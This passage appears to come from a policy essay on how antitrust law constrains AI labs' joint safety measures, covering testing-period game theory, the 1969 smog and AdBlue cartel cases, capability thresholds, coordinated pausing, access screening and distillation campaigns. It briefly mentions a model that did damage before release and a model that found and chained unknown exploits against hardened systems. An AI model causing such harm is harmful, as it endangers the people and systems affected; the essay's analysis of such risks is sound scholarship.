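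The result depends on the amounts involved. A lab that cuts its testing to 30 days gains $30 million in sales and adds $15 million to its own expected accident costs. If an accident cost each lab more than $1 billion, or if an early release shifted less than $15 million in sales, each lab would choose 90 days without any agreement. Much of the disagreement over whether labs need to coordinate is about these two quantities, and nobody outside the labs has good figures for either. The labs' calculations also leave out harm to the public. If an accident did $10 billion of damage to the public, 60 more days of testing on one model would prevent $300 million of expected harm, ten times the sales at stake.

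An agreement to test for 90 days would raise each lab's payoff to $40 million, but either lab could still gain another $15 million by breaking it. The labs would need a way to check on each other and a penalty of more than $15 million for releasing early. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this creates a legal problem. Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection might make a pause effective, but they are also good evidence that the competitors made an agreement.

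The game also shows why a court would be suspicious of a joint delay. Suppose there are no accidents, but waiting together lets each lab sell its old model at a high price for longer and earn an extra $10 million. Each lab now makes $60 million if both wait and $50 million if both hurry. If only one hurries, it makes $80 million and the other makes $20 million. As before, each is tempted to release early and both gain from a deal to wait, but the delay now protects nobody. A judge who sees only that rivals wanted to wait together cannot tell whether the delay would prevent accidents or just keep prices high.

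One lab's public promise to test for 90 days changes little in a single round, because its rival can release after 30 days and make 55. Promises are more useful when labs release one model after another and can see how long the others tested. Each lab can then keep to 90 days for as long as its rival does, without any agreement between them. A lab that breaks this pattern by releasing early gains 15 once and loses 30 in every later round, so keeping to 90 days is the better choice if the lab values each round at more than a third of the one before.

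This patience requires labs to believe that later rounds matter and to be able to observe one another's testing. They may not believe later rounds matter if they expect the faster lab to use its model to build a successor and gain a permanent lead. Dario Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside each lab, which Anthropic has adopted on its own, might make testing easier to observe. If the evaluators published how long each model spent in testing, rivals could check one another's testing times without speaking to one another.

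A legal minimum of 90 days removes the 30-day option. Each lab then makes 40, and Felstead notes that competitors who comply with a binding law are not conspiring. The law would have to cover every serious competitor, since a third lab outside its jurisdiction could release after 30 days and take the early customers from both. A fixed period would also delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and 90 days might still be too short for the most dangerous.

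### The smog case

On 10 January 1969 the US Justice Department brought a civil case against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used joint safety work to agree to delay air pollution controls for cars. The government itself had encouraged the companies to work together on the problem, Time magazine reported that month.

The case centred on a device that fed unburned gases from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back into the cylinders to burn. It cost the customer $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all new cars starting with the 1963 models, but the government alleged that they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also accused them of lying when they said it was technologically impossible to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models. According to the government, they changed their minds only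 because firms outside the industry had developed similar devices.

Fifteen states gave more detail in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the companies had agreed to limit publicity about their research and to install pollution equipment only on a uniform date, which they then agreed at least three times to try to delay. According to the states, some manufacturers were willing in 1961 to fit the crankcase device nationally for the 1962 model year, and would have done so without the industry-wide agreement.

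At the time, the delay looked like early action. Abraham Ribicoff, the US health secretary, had threatened to ask Congress to require the device unless the carmakers agreed to fit it to all 1964 models. They chose the 1963 models instead, and an earlier report in Time said they had outdone Ribicoff. If the later allegations are true, the industry was praised for acting a year early after its companies had agreed to delay the device by a year. Outsiders could not detect the delay because they did not know what each company would have done alone.

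No court decided whether the allegations were true. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment, and the parties then negotiated over the civil case for eight months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969). They settled in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The companies refused to admit liability. An admission would have helped private plaintiffs seeking treble damages, and by late 1970 there were seventeen private antitrust suits over the same conduct, according to the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Reply Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970).

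The original decree covered much more than dates. According to a summary accompanying a later order by the supervising judge, Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, the decree prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these terms, allowing the companies to do lawful joint research and make joint statements to regulators, provided they did not agree to withhold individual ones. It still barred any agreement "to delay installation of Devices or otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates".

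The most useful lesson for AI labs is that the 1982 judgment let competitors develop a safety technology together but required each to decide for itself when to install it. The government had earlier encouraged joint work but still sued over timing. A uniform date is especially harmful when one firm is ready to move first, because it removes the pressure on the others to catch up. Chrysler protested that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, much as AI companies now argue that antitrust law discourages cooperation on safety.

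The analogy fails in an important respect, because the carmakers allegedly delayed safety equipment while they kept selling the hazardous product. Labs that agreed to test for longer would delay the hazardous product itself until the safety work was done. The smog agreement left more pollution in the air, whereas a testing agreement could reduce the chance of an accident. This is a good moral reason to treat the labs differently, but it may not be a good legal one. The carmakers' alleged agreement did not reduce the number of cars they sold, while the labs would be keeping whole products off the market, which is closer to what the NCAA did.

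The smog case is a closer warning of what a testing agreement might become. Suppose one lab would have tested its next model for 150 days, and the industry then agrees on a minimum of 90. The lab's managers now have a respectable reason to stop at 90, and they need not be embarrassed if a rival tests for longer. A minimum that the labs set for themselves can become a maximum, and the companies least interested in testing would help set it.

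### Four cases near the line

Exchanging launch dates is dangerous for labs even if they don't agree to change them, because launch plans are competitively sensitive information. The exchange would also achieve little. In a single round of the game, 30 days of testing is the better choice whatever the rival is planning, so knowing the rival's date makes no difference. Over many rounds, each lab does need to know how long the others tested, but it can learn this after the release from a published report that contains nothing about future plans. Labs that test each other's unreleased models do have to schedule the work, but they could give their calendars to a neutral tester instead of to each other.

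A joint promise to test every model for 90 days is much more useful for safety, moving both labs from 10 to 40 in the game, but it is harder to defend legally. It is an agreement among competitors about how soon they may sell, and unless it is part of a larger project, a court could well treat it as a naked output restriction. The labs would face less legal risk if they agreed on which tests a good evaluation includes and left each company to decide whether and when to run them. The list of tests would also be a better measure of safety than the number of days, since three months of testing by two engineers may find less than one month by fifty. But each lab would still be tempted to hurry.

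A recent executive order asks labs to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release, and Just Security cites earlier reports that officials had considered 90. A lab that offered 90 days alone might lose ground to its rivals. If several labs offered it together, they would be agreeing to delay their releases while the government tested their models. The Just Security contributors, who helped develop a bill to protect such agreements, think antitrust fears would probably stop the companies from making the offer.

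The labs might avoid part of this difficulty by giving government testers access 60 days earlier, while the model is still in training, and keeping their original release dates. This would still be an agreement among competitors, but it need not keep any product off the market, so it should have a better chance under the rule of reason. The Hugging Face incident also supports earlier access on safety grounds, since the model did its damage before any release. The labs could also jointly ask the government to require 90 days of everyone, much as the 1982 judgment let the carmakers make joint statements to their regulators.

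Sometimes a lab delays its model after a rival announces a delay, which is lawful if the lab decided independently. The law firm Duane Morris quotes Judge Richard Posner's opinion in a 2015 case about text-message prices, which held that a firm may raise its price hoping competitors will follow, as long as it doesn't communicate with them about the increase. By the same reasoning, a lab may postpone a release hoping others will too.

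Labs' statements to one another and to the public could change that. A lab that announces "we will wait if our competitors wait" has made something close to an offer, and a rival that responds by postponing its own model may appear to have accepted. The rival would have a much better defence if its records showed that it waited because of its own test results.

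## Capability thresholds that trigger restraint

A lab that delays a model because of its own test results needs a rule for deciding which results are bad enough to justify a delay. The usual rule is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the lab has said in advance that it will add safeguards, delay or stop. Labs set out these thresholds in their safety frameworks. Unlike a fixed testing period, a threshold should delay only dangerous models.

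Every threshold has three parts: what is measured, the level that triggers a response, and the response the developer promises. Most of the legal risk lies in the response, because rivals who agree to stop work on any model that reaches the level are agreeing to limit output.

### How a threshold works in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and AI that improves itself. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. A model reaches that level for cyber attack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

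OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports measurements from several sources. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that contamination had inflated the score, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

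No benchmark score corresponds exactly to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI had to use its judgment. Its automated tests have pass marks that indicate when a model may have reached a capability level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and gives a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI held back some training, strengthened its protections, decided that they were sufficient, and released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The Critical level, the framework's highest, therefore set conditions on the release without preventing it, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework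 before any model became this capable. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might qualify as Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Astra went through two tests that are easy to confuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the first an enabling capability threshold, meaning an ability that could lead to extreme harm without safeguards. The second is an acceptable development or deployment threshold, which a model passes if the risk remaining after safeguards is tolerable. An agreement among labs that covered only dangerous abilities would leave each lab free to decide that its own safeguards were good enough.

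In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the processing power used in training, which is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, but nobody can yet estimate either reliably. An outcome-based threshold depends on how much a model would help an attacker complete a particular scenario, but realistic scenarios are hard to define and test. Capability thresholds are the most common choice for biological risks because labs can measure capabilities, which track risk better than computing power does.

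### What the Forum has agreed on

If competition law limits cooperation on capability thresholds, a safety body would probably work freely on measuring capabilities, more cautiously on where to set the thresholds, and very little on what companies do when a model crosses one. The Frontier Model Forum's publications largely fit this pattern, with one exception.

Measurement gets the most detail. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum lists tasks that may show whether a model has reached a dangerous level, such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols, helping to acquire materials, and doing biological research without supervision. It recommends several kinds of evidence because no single test is likely to be conclusive. These include uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The Forum admits nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is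 enough.

The members have also moved towards a common threshold for biology. In May 2025, all six had some version of a threshold that a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use biological weapons, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus. But it leaves "significantly" undefined, so two labs could get the same result from the same study and disagree about whether their models had crossed the threshold.

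The Frontier Model Forum has published much less about how labs should respond when a model crosses a threshold. It recommends using the biological threshold mainly to decide whether a lab should assess the risk further or add safeguards. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly describes thresholds as showing when a model needs deeper inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. The Forum's June 2025 report acknowledges that members' frameworks may require them to pause, but it proposes no common rule for when they should pause, for how long, or what their competitors should do in the meantime.

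The exception is in the same report, where the Frontier Model Forum considers what a lab should do if its competitors use weaker safeguards. It suggests that developers could commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to make this possible. This comes close to a joint promise about responses, but it is one sentence in a technical report, and it concerns the strength of safeguards, so it would not oblige anyone to stop.

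Competition law is only one possible reason for the pattern. The Forum has agreed on least where the science is least mature, and the lack of good data on what a novice can do with a model could by itself explain why engineers have not defined "significant". The Forum has also said publicly that it wants consensus on the word, which would be odd if its lawyers had ruled the subject out. Immature science is a weaker explanation for the lack of a common rule on how to respond when a model crosses a threshold, because labs already know how to stop a training run. That gap more likely reflects legal caution or the labs' wish to keep control of the decision, and the publications do not show which.

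### How the labs' thresholds compare

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

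Only a handful of firms had published safety frameworks when the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* described the field after the summit. By June 2025 more than a dozen had, including all six Forum members. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to adopt thresholds, but each company chooses its own. This probably kept the antitrust risk low. The governments' involvement would have been weaker protection, since the US government also encouraged the carmakers' joint pollution work before suing them over it. But sixteen separate frameworks do little to reassure a lab that its competitors will hold back when it does.

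The table compares three labs. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's entries come from the version of its policy that applied until February 2026, which tied each level to required safeguards. Google DeepMind's biological entry is from May 2025, and its other entries are from the September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework.

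| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with tools available in 2021. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | Lower level: significantly helps people with basic scientific training, compared with online resources in 2023. Higher level: substantially helps a moderately resourced state program | Significantly helps an actor with few resources, substantially increasing its ability to cause mass casualties |
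| Cyber attack | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this against many well-protected critical systems using unknown flaws, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | No formal threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Lower level: automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: dramatically speeds up the growth of AI capabilities | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates the work of any Google team improving AI at a similar cost |
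| Promised response | High: security controls and, for weapons and cyber attack, safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Required safeguards, or a pause if they are not ready | Internal review of the safety case before release, and stronger recommended security |

Some models would reach one company's biological threshold but not another's, even though the thresholds look similar. For example, a model might help a trained virologist design a dangerous new pathogen but be of little use to a beginner. It would reach OpenAI's Critical level, and OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It might also reach Anthropic's higher level. It would not clearly reach Google DeepMind's level, which concerns actors with few resources, or Amazon's, which, as listed in the Frontier Model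 Forum's 2025 comparison, covers only non-experts.

The thresholds for AI research are even harder to compare, because each company measures a model partly against its own staff. OpenAI's High level also requires only security controls, so a model could greatly speed up the company's research without OpenAI having to slow down. At the Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that OpenAI added in September 2026 that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", but someone would still have to decide what counts as safe.

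### What happens when a rival does not hold back

If a lab stops at its threshold, a competitor may release a similar model with weaker safeguards. By June 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all included provisions for this in their frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum had compared them.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released or developed a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove it. Google's provision is looser. Its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones, because safeguards that few companies use have much less social value.

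Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then keep more conservative safeguards than that competitor and lobby for regulation. This rule would be hard to apply properly, because a lab cannot easily know what a competitor is about to achieve without private information about its unreleased models. Competition law discourages labs from sharing that information. A lab relying on rumours and public statements could easily relax its safeguards by mistake.

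These provisions allow the least careful capable lab to weaken everyone else's safeguards. A related problem arises when labs measure a model's danger against whatever is already available. Suppose each lab will release a model only if it raises the chance of a biological attack by at most 10% over existing tools, and five labs in turn release models that reach this limit. Every lab follows its rule, but the chance of an attack ends up 61% higher (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The Forum calls this "risk creep". With a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, the second release would break the rule because it would bring the total increase to 21%. But a lab with a fixed baseline might have to hold back a model that adds no risk beyond that of models its competitors already sell.

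Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its policy dropped a promise it had made since 2023 to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready when a model reached the next level. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July opens with recommendations for the whole industry and commits the company to a safety roadmap and to risk reports with outside review.

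In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have stated the condition from the start. The company's position also has some merit, because a promise it would abandon under pressure gives competitors and the public false confidence. But the change also has a legal drawback, since Anthropic gave up a pledge it could keep without dealing with any competitor.

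Four months later Anthropic published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner", as Felstead quotes it. This offer depends on competitors accepting it, so it raises the antitrust problem that the old pledge avoided. Anthropic can still restrain itself without them. In November 2026 it adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

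### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing* proposes a way to turn separate thresholds into a joint response. Felstead summarizes it in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models and does not publish related research.
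3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They too pause similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The main innovation is the third step, in which one lab's test result affects the others. This could make labs more willing to report bad results, because a lab whose model fails does not fall behind while its competitors carry on. But if one lab's model is good at designing pathogens, its competitors face the difficult question of which of their own models are "similar", and a lab that wants to keep going has an incentive to define the word narrowly.

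Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes developers pause. In the voluntary version, labs make no commitments and pause only because of public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this version but doubts it would work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. The voluntary version still carries some legal risk if labs notify one another privately.

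In the second version, labs sign a pausing agreement. They hire a third party to test their models, and they promise to notify one another of failures and to stop certain work until a model meets the safety thresholds. This is the most reliable version that does not need a law, but it has the greatest antitrust risk, because a court could well treat it as a naked output restriction.

The third version replaces the agreement among labs with separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor. Each lab promises to pause if the auditor reports that its model, or another developer's, has failed. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. He also says the auditor might be treated as a standards body, since a US statute applies the rule of reason to standards development. But the statute's definition of a standards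 development organization excludes participating companies, so the statute might protect the auditor more than the labs.

Labs that sign separate contracts could still be found to have an agreement with one another. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a chain of cinemas sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding minimum ticket prices for later showings, and each distributor could see that the others had received it. The Supreme Court held that distributors who went along, knowing the plan called for joint action, had joined a conspiracy even without agreeing with one another directly. A lab that signs the auditor's contract would likewise know that its competitors were signing the same one, and the contract would make little sense unless they did. The labs' best hope would be the rule of reason, under which they could argue that their tests were objective and that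 each pause went no further than the danger required.

In the fourth version, the law requires labs to pause, which largely removes the antitrust problem, as a legal minimum testing period would. A legislature would have to pass the law and specify which failures trigger a pause. In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A national law would not bind competitors abroad, whereas one condition in Anthropic's June essay was that well-resourced labs in several countries stop on the same terms.

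### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause also include a way for each lab to check that the others have stopped, and clear rules about what starts and ends the pause and who decides. Each feature also helps to prove an agreement, as Felstead warned, but some are easier to do without than others.

A lab can't respond to a competitor's failed test unless it knows about it, so a coordinated pause needs some kind of notice. But if a lab receives a private message about a rival's failed test and stops work that week, a plaintiff can show both the message and the reaction. Without the message, the plaintiff could show only parallel conduct.

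Verification matters because each lab gains by continuing while the others wait. In the two-lab example of a 90-day testing period, breaking the promise was worth $15 million. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) describes the same problem in cartels, whose members must be able to detect one another's secret price cuts. A lab might need to let inspectors see its training records or computing use. This would reassure its competitors, but it would also give a court a written record of what everyone had promised to stop doing.

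Penalties are the hardest feature to explain as independent conduct. A lab acting on its own owes its competitors nothing if it changes its mind, so a contract that made it pay them or excluded it from shared research would be close to conclusive proof of an agreement. The penalty might also have to be very large to deter a company with a large lead from cheating.

Proving that an agreement exists does not settle whether it is lawful. If a court applied the rule of reason, detailed terms could help the labs. A contract that names the dangerous capability, ends the pause when the developer has fixed it, and leaves disputes to an independent expert looks more like a safety measure than a vague understanding that everybody will slow down. The vague understanding would be harder to prove, but also harder to justify once proved. Under the per se rule, though, detailed terms would only make the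 plaintiff's case easier.

Labs can obtain some of these features without promising one another anything. A lab could publicly announce a failed test, so that competitors, customers and regulators all learn of it. An outside evaluator could verify its conduct, and in October 2026 Anthropic agreed to independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A regulator could impose penalties. Each of these measures makes it easier for a lab to stop alone and for others to see that it has, but none obliges a competitor to stop. Would-be attackers might also learn from a public announcement which model is worth stealing.

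### How a shared minimum can become a maximum

A shared threshold, like a shared testing period, can discourage the more careful labs from doing better. The European Commission dealt with a similar problem on 8 July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for colluding with Daimler over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

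The carmakers were developing a system that removes harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, and exchanged sensitive information about their plans. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean emissions beyond the legal minimum and had removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would compete by doing so.

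This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, without price fixing or market sharing, and the Commission reduced the fines because the case was new. The carmakers colluded over how far to exceed the legal emissions standard, so meeting that standard was no defence. This case is closer to an argument over thresholds than the American smog case, because it concerned how well equipment would work rather than when carmakers would install it.

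The same thing could happen by accident in AI. Suppose three labs measure what share of the steps in making a pathogen a novice can complete with a model's help. One lab would stop work at 20%, another at 30%, and the third at 50%. If they want a common threshold and any of them can refuse to sign, the third lab has little reason to accept less than 50%. The first two labs could still stop earlier, but they could also use the standard as an excuse not to. If both moved to 50%, the agreement would have made them less careful without making the third lab any safer.

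An agreement could improve the result if the labs would otherwise keep relaxing their thresholds in response to one another. If competition were about to push all three to 80%, an agreed 50% would be better. Judging this requires knowing what each lab would do without an agreement, which the labs have reasons to misrepresent. The carmakers' case was easier because the Commission had evidence that the companies could do better and that they had told one another they would not try.

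Labs could reduce the danger by agreeing in writing that the threshold is only a minimum and that each of them may stop earlier without telling the others. They should also avoid discussing how far each plans to exceed it. The Commission gave the carmakers guidance on the parts of their joint work that raised no concerns, including standardizing the AdBlue filler neck, discussing quality standards for the fluid, and jointly developing a software platform for dosing it. The closest equivalents for AI labs would be common test formats and shared evaluation software. A private understanding that nobody will hold a model back below the agreed level would be much closer to what the Commission punished.

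## Prices and terms of access

A lab that releases a model sets its prices and terms of access. Prices include subscription fees, discounts, free allowances and the charge per token (the fragment of text by which labs meter use). Terms of access cover which customers the lab accepts, what identity checks they must pass, which version of the model each tier gets, and what will make the lab close an account. Rival labs have little safety reason to discuss prices but a strong one to discuss access, because a lab that screens its users carefully achieves much less if its rivals do not.

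### What the ban on price talk costs

Price fixing is the clearest antitrust offence. Competitors who agree on a price cannot defend themselves by showing that it was reasonable. Judge William Howard Taft rejected that defence in the Addyston Pipe case in 1898, and courts have since refused to decide what a fair price would be. The ban also covers terms that work like prices. In Catalano v. Target Sales (1980), the Supreme Court treated beer wholesalers' agreement to stop giving shops interest-free credit as price fixing. Labs that agreed to end free accounts would be in a similar position, even if they only wanted to make abuse more expensive.

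The most plausible safety reason to discuss prices is the cost of safeguards. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10, and monitoring for misuse adds $1 to the cost of providing them. A lab that monitors alone must absorb the dollar or charge $11 while its rival charges $10. But if both labs monitor, the price will probably rise towards $11 without any discussion of prices. The labs therefore need to agree only on a monitoring standard. Agreeing on a $1 surcharge would not ensure safety, since a lab could collect the dollar and skimp on the monitoring.

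A safety body might also want to know what safeguards cost, so that smaller developers could budget for them. Cost figures are competitively sensitive, but a neutral researcher could collect them and publish averages that identify no company. Overall, the ban on discussing prices seems to exclude very little safety work.

### The engineers' safety defence

A lab accused of a joint restraint on price or access would probably argue that the restraint protected public safety. The main obstacle to that defense is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. From 1964 its code of ethics forbade members to give clients any figure that would let them compare prices before choosing an engineer. If a client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. Clients were supposed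 to choose an engineer on background and reputation, negotiate a fee with that engineer alone, and approach another only if the talks failed.

The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts but defended the ban on safety grounds, arguing that engineers competing on price would be tempted to skimp on the time and money needed to design an economical and efficient structure. The trial judge ruled against the ban without deciding whether the argument was true.

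The Supreme Court agreed that he didn't need to decide. The ban could protect quality only by keeping fees up, so the Court thought the society's defence confirmed that the ban restrained competition. An individual client may legally pay more for a careful engineer, and an individual engineer may refuse to quote a price until he understands the job, but the society had imposed its own view of the costs and benefits of competition on every customer. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm. Only Congress could make exceptions, as it had for insurance and farm cooperatives.

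This is a problem for a lab that pleads safety. Labs usually complain that competition forces them to release models too early or serve customers they would rather refuse, which closely resembles the engineers' complaint about low bids. A court might refuse to weigh even excellent evidence that a lab's model could help someone make a pathogen. The subscribers' suit against four labs could test this if it gets that far.

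In the same decision, though, the Court noted that lower courts had upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety if they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or shielding the seller from liability. Its example was Tripoli v. Wella (1970), in which a maker of hair products had barred its distributors from selling professional products to the public. The example should help a lab that forbids a cloud provider to resell its model to unverified users. It would help several labs acting together much less, because the case involved a single company restricting its own distributors.

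The Court also objected that the engineers' ban covered simple and complicated projects alike, and it approved an order that left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. By analogy, labs could more easily defend a rule against helping unverified users with particular dangerous laboratory work than a general restriction on advanced models. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist thought the majority left too little flexibility for professional rules, but they still voted against the society.

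### Why one lab's refusal is not enough

An attacker refused by one lab can try another. Suppose four labs offer equally capable models and each has an independent 90% chance of detecting an attacker. An attacker who tries all four has a 34% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). If the labs warned one another about everyone they caught, and could recognise the person again, that chance would fall to 10%, because the attacker would have to get past the first lab.

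The same arrangement would magnify mistakes. If each lab wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand, a person with accounts at all four has about a 0.4% chance of being wrongly flagged by at least one, and that single error could lock them out of all four. That person might be a biologist whose work requires asking the questions that look most suspicious. The benefit also depends on recognising attackers who return under new names, which is often the hardest part.

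A joint refusal to serve someone is a group boycott, and courts have condemned boycotts even when their aims were respectable. In Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC (1941), dress designers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the harm done by copying did not justify the boycott. In FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers would use them to deny patients proper care. The Court rejected this argument too, relying on National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978).

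Not every group boycott is per se illegal. In the dentists' case, the Court said it had generally limited the per se rule to boycotts in which powerful firms refuse to deal with customers or suppliers to discourage them from doing business with a competitor. Labs that refused to help a suspected terrorist would have no such purpose, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the plaintiff would be unlikely to get much sympathy. The legal risk is greater when the refused customer is a small AI company, a rival's business partner or a researcher who criticises the labs.

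Sharing warnings without agreeing to act on them is legally much safer. In Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States (1925), cement makers shared information about customers who had not paid, and about building contracts that some contractors used to get more cement than they needed at a favorable price. The Supreme Court found no violation because sellers may exchange information to protect themselves from fraud, and each cement maker had decided for itself whether to give a customer credit.

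Labs could adopt the same arrangement for customer screening. One lab would report that it had closed an account for attempted weapons work, and the others would check their own records and decide for themselves what to do. This would provide much of the safety benefit in clear cases, because few labs would knowingly keep such a customer. It would help less with a large paying customer whose behaviour was only suspicious, since the lab with the weakest policy could still accept the customer.

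Companies that make DNA to order formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members use a common protocol to screen both their customers and the sequences they order, apparently without an antitrust challenge. This suggests that rivals can share a minimum standard for checking customers when the danger is specific. AI labs have a harder job, because a DNA company can compare an order with known pathogens, while a question to a chatbot may be dangerous only in combination with many others.

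### The distillation campaigns

Distillation can undermine every rule on access to a model. If an outsider distils the model and publishes the copy's weights, anyone can run the copy without an account, and no lab can cut them off.

Chinese labs' use of American models became a public issue after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that the company had copied parts of ChatGPT, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each disclosed distillation campaigns against their own services. Anthropic gave the most detailed account, reporting that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions, according to the summary in Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Sokhansanj's *Responding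 to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) cites 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 150,000 for DeepSeek.

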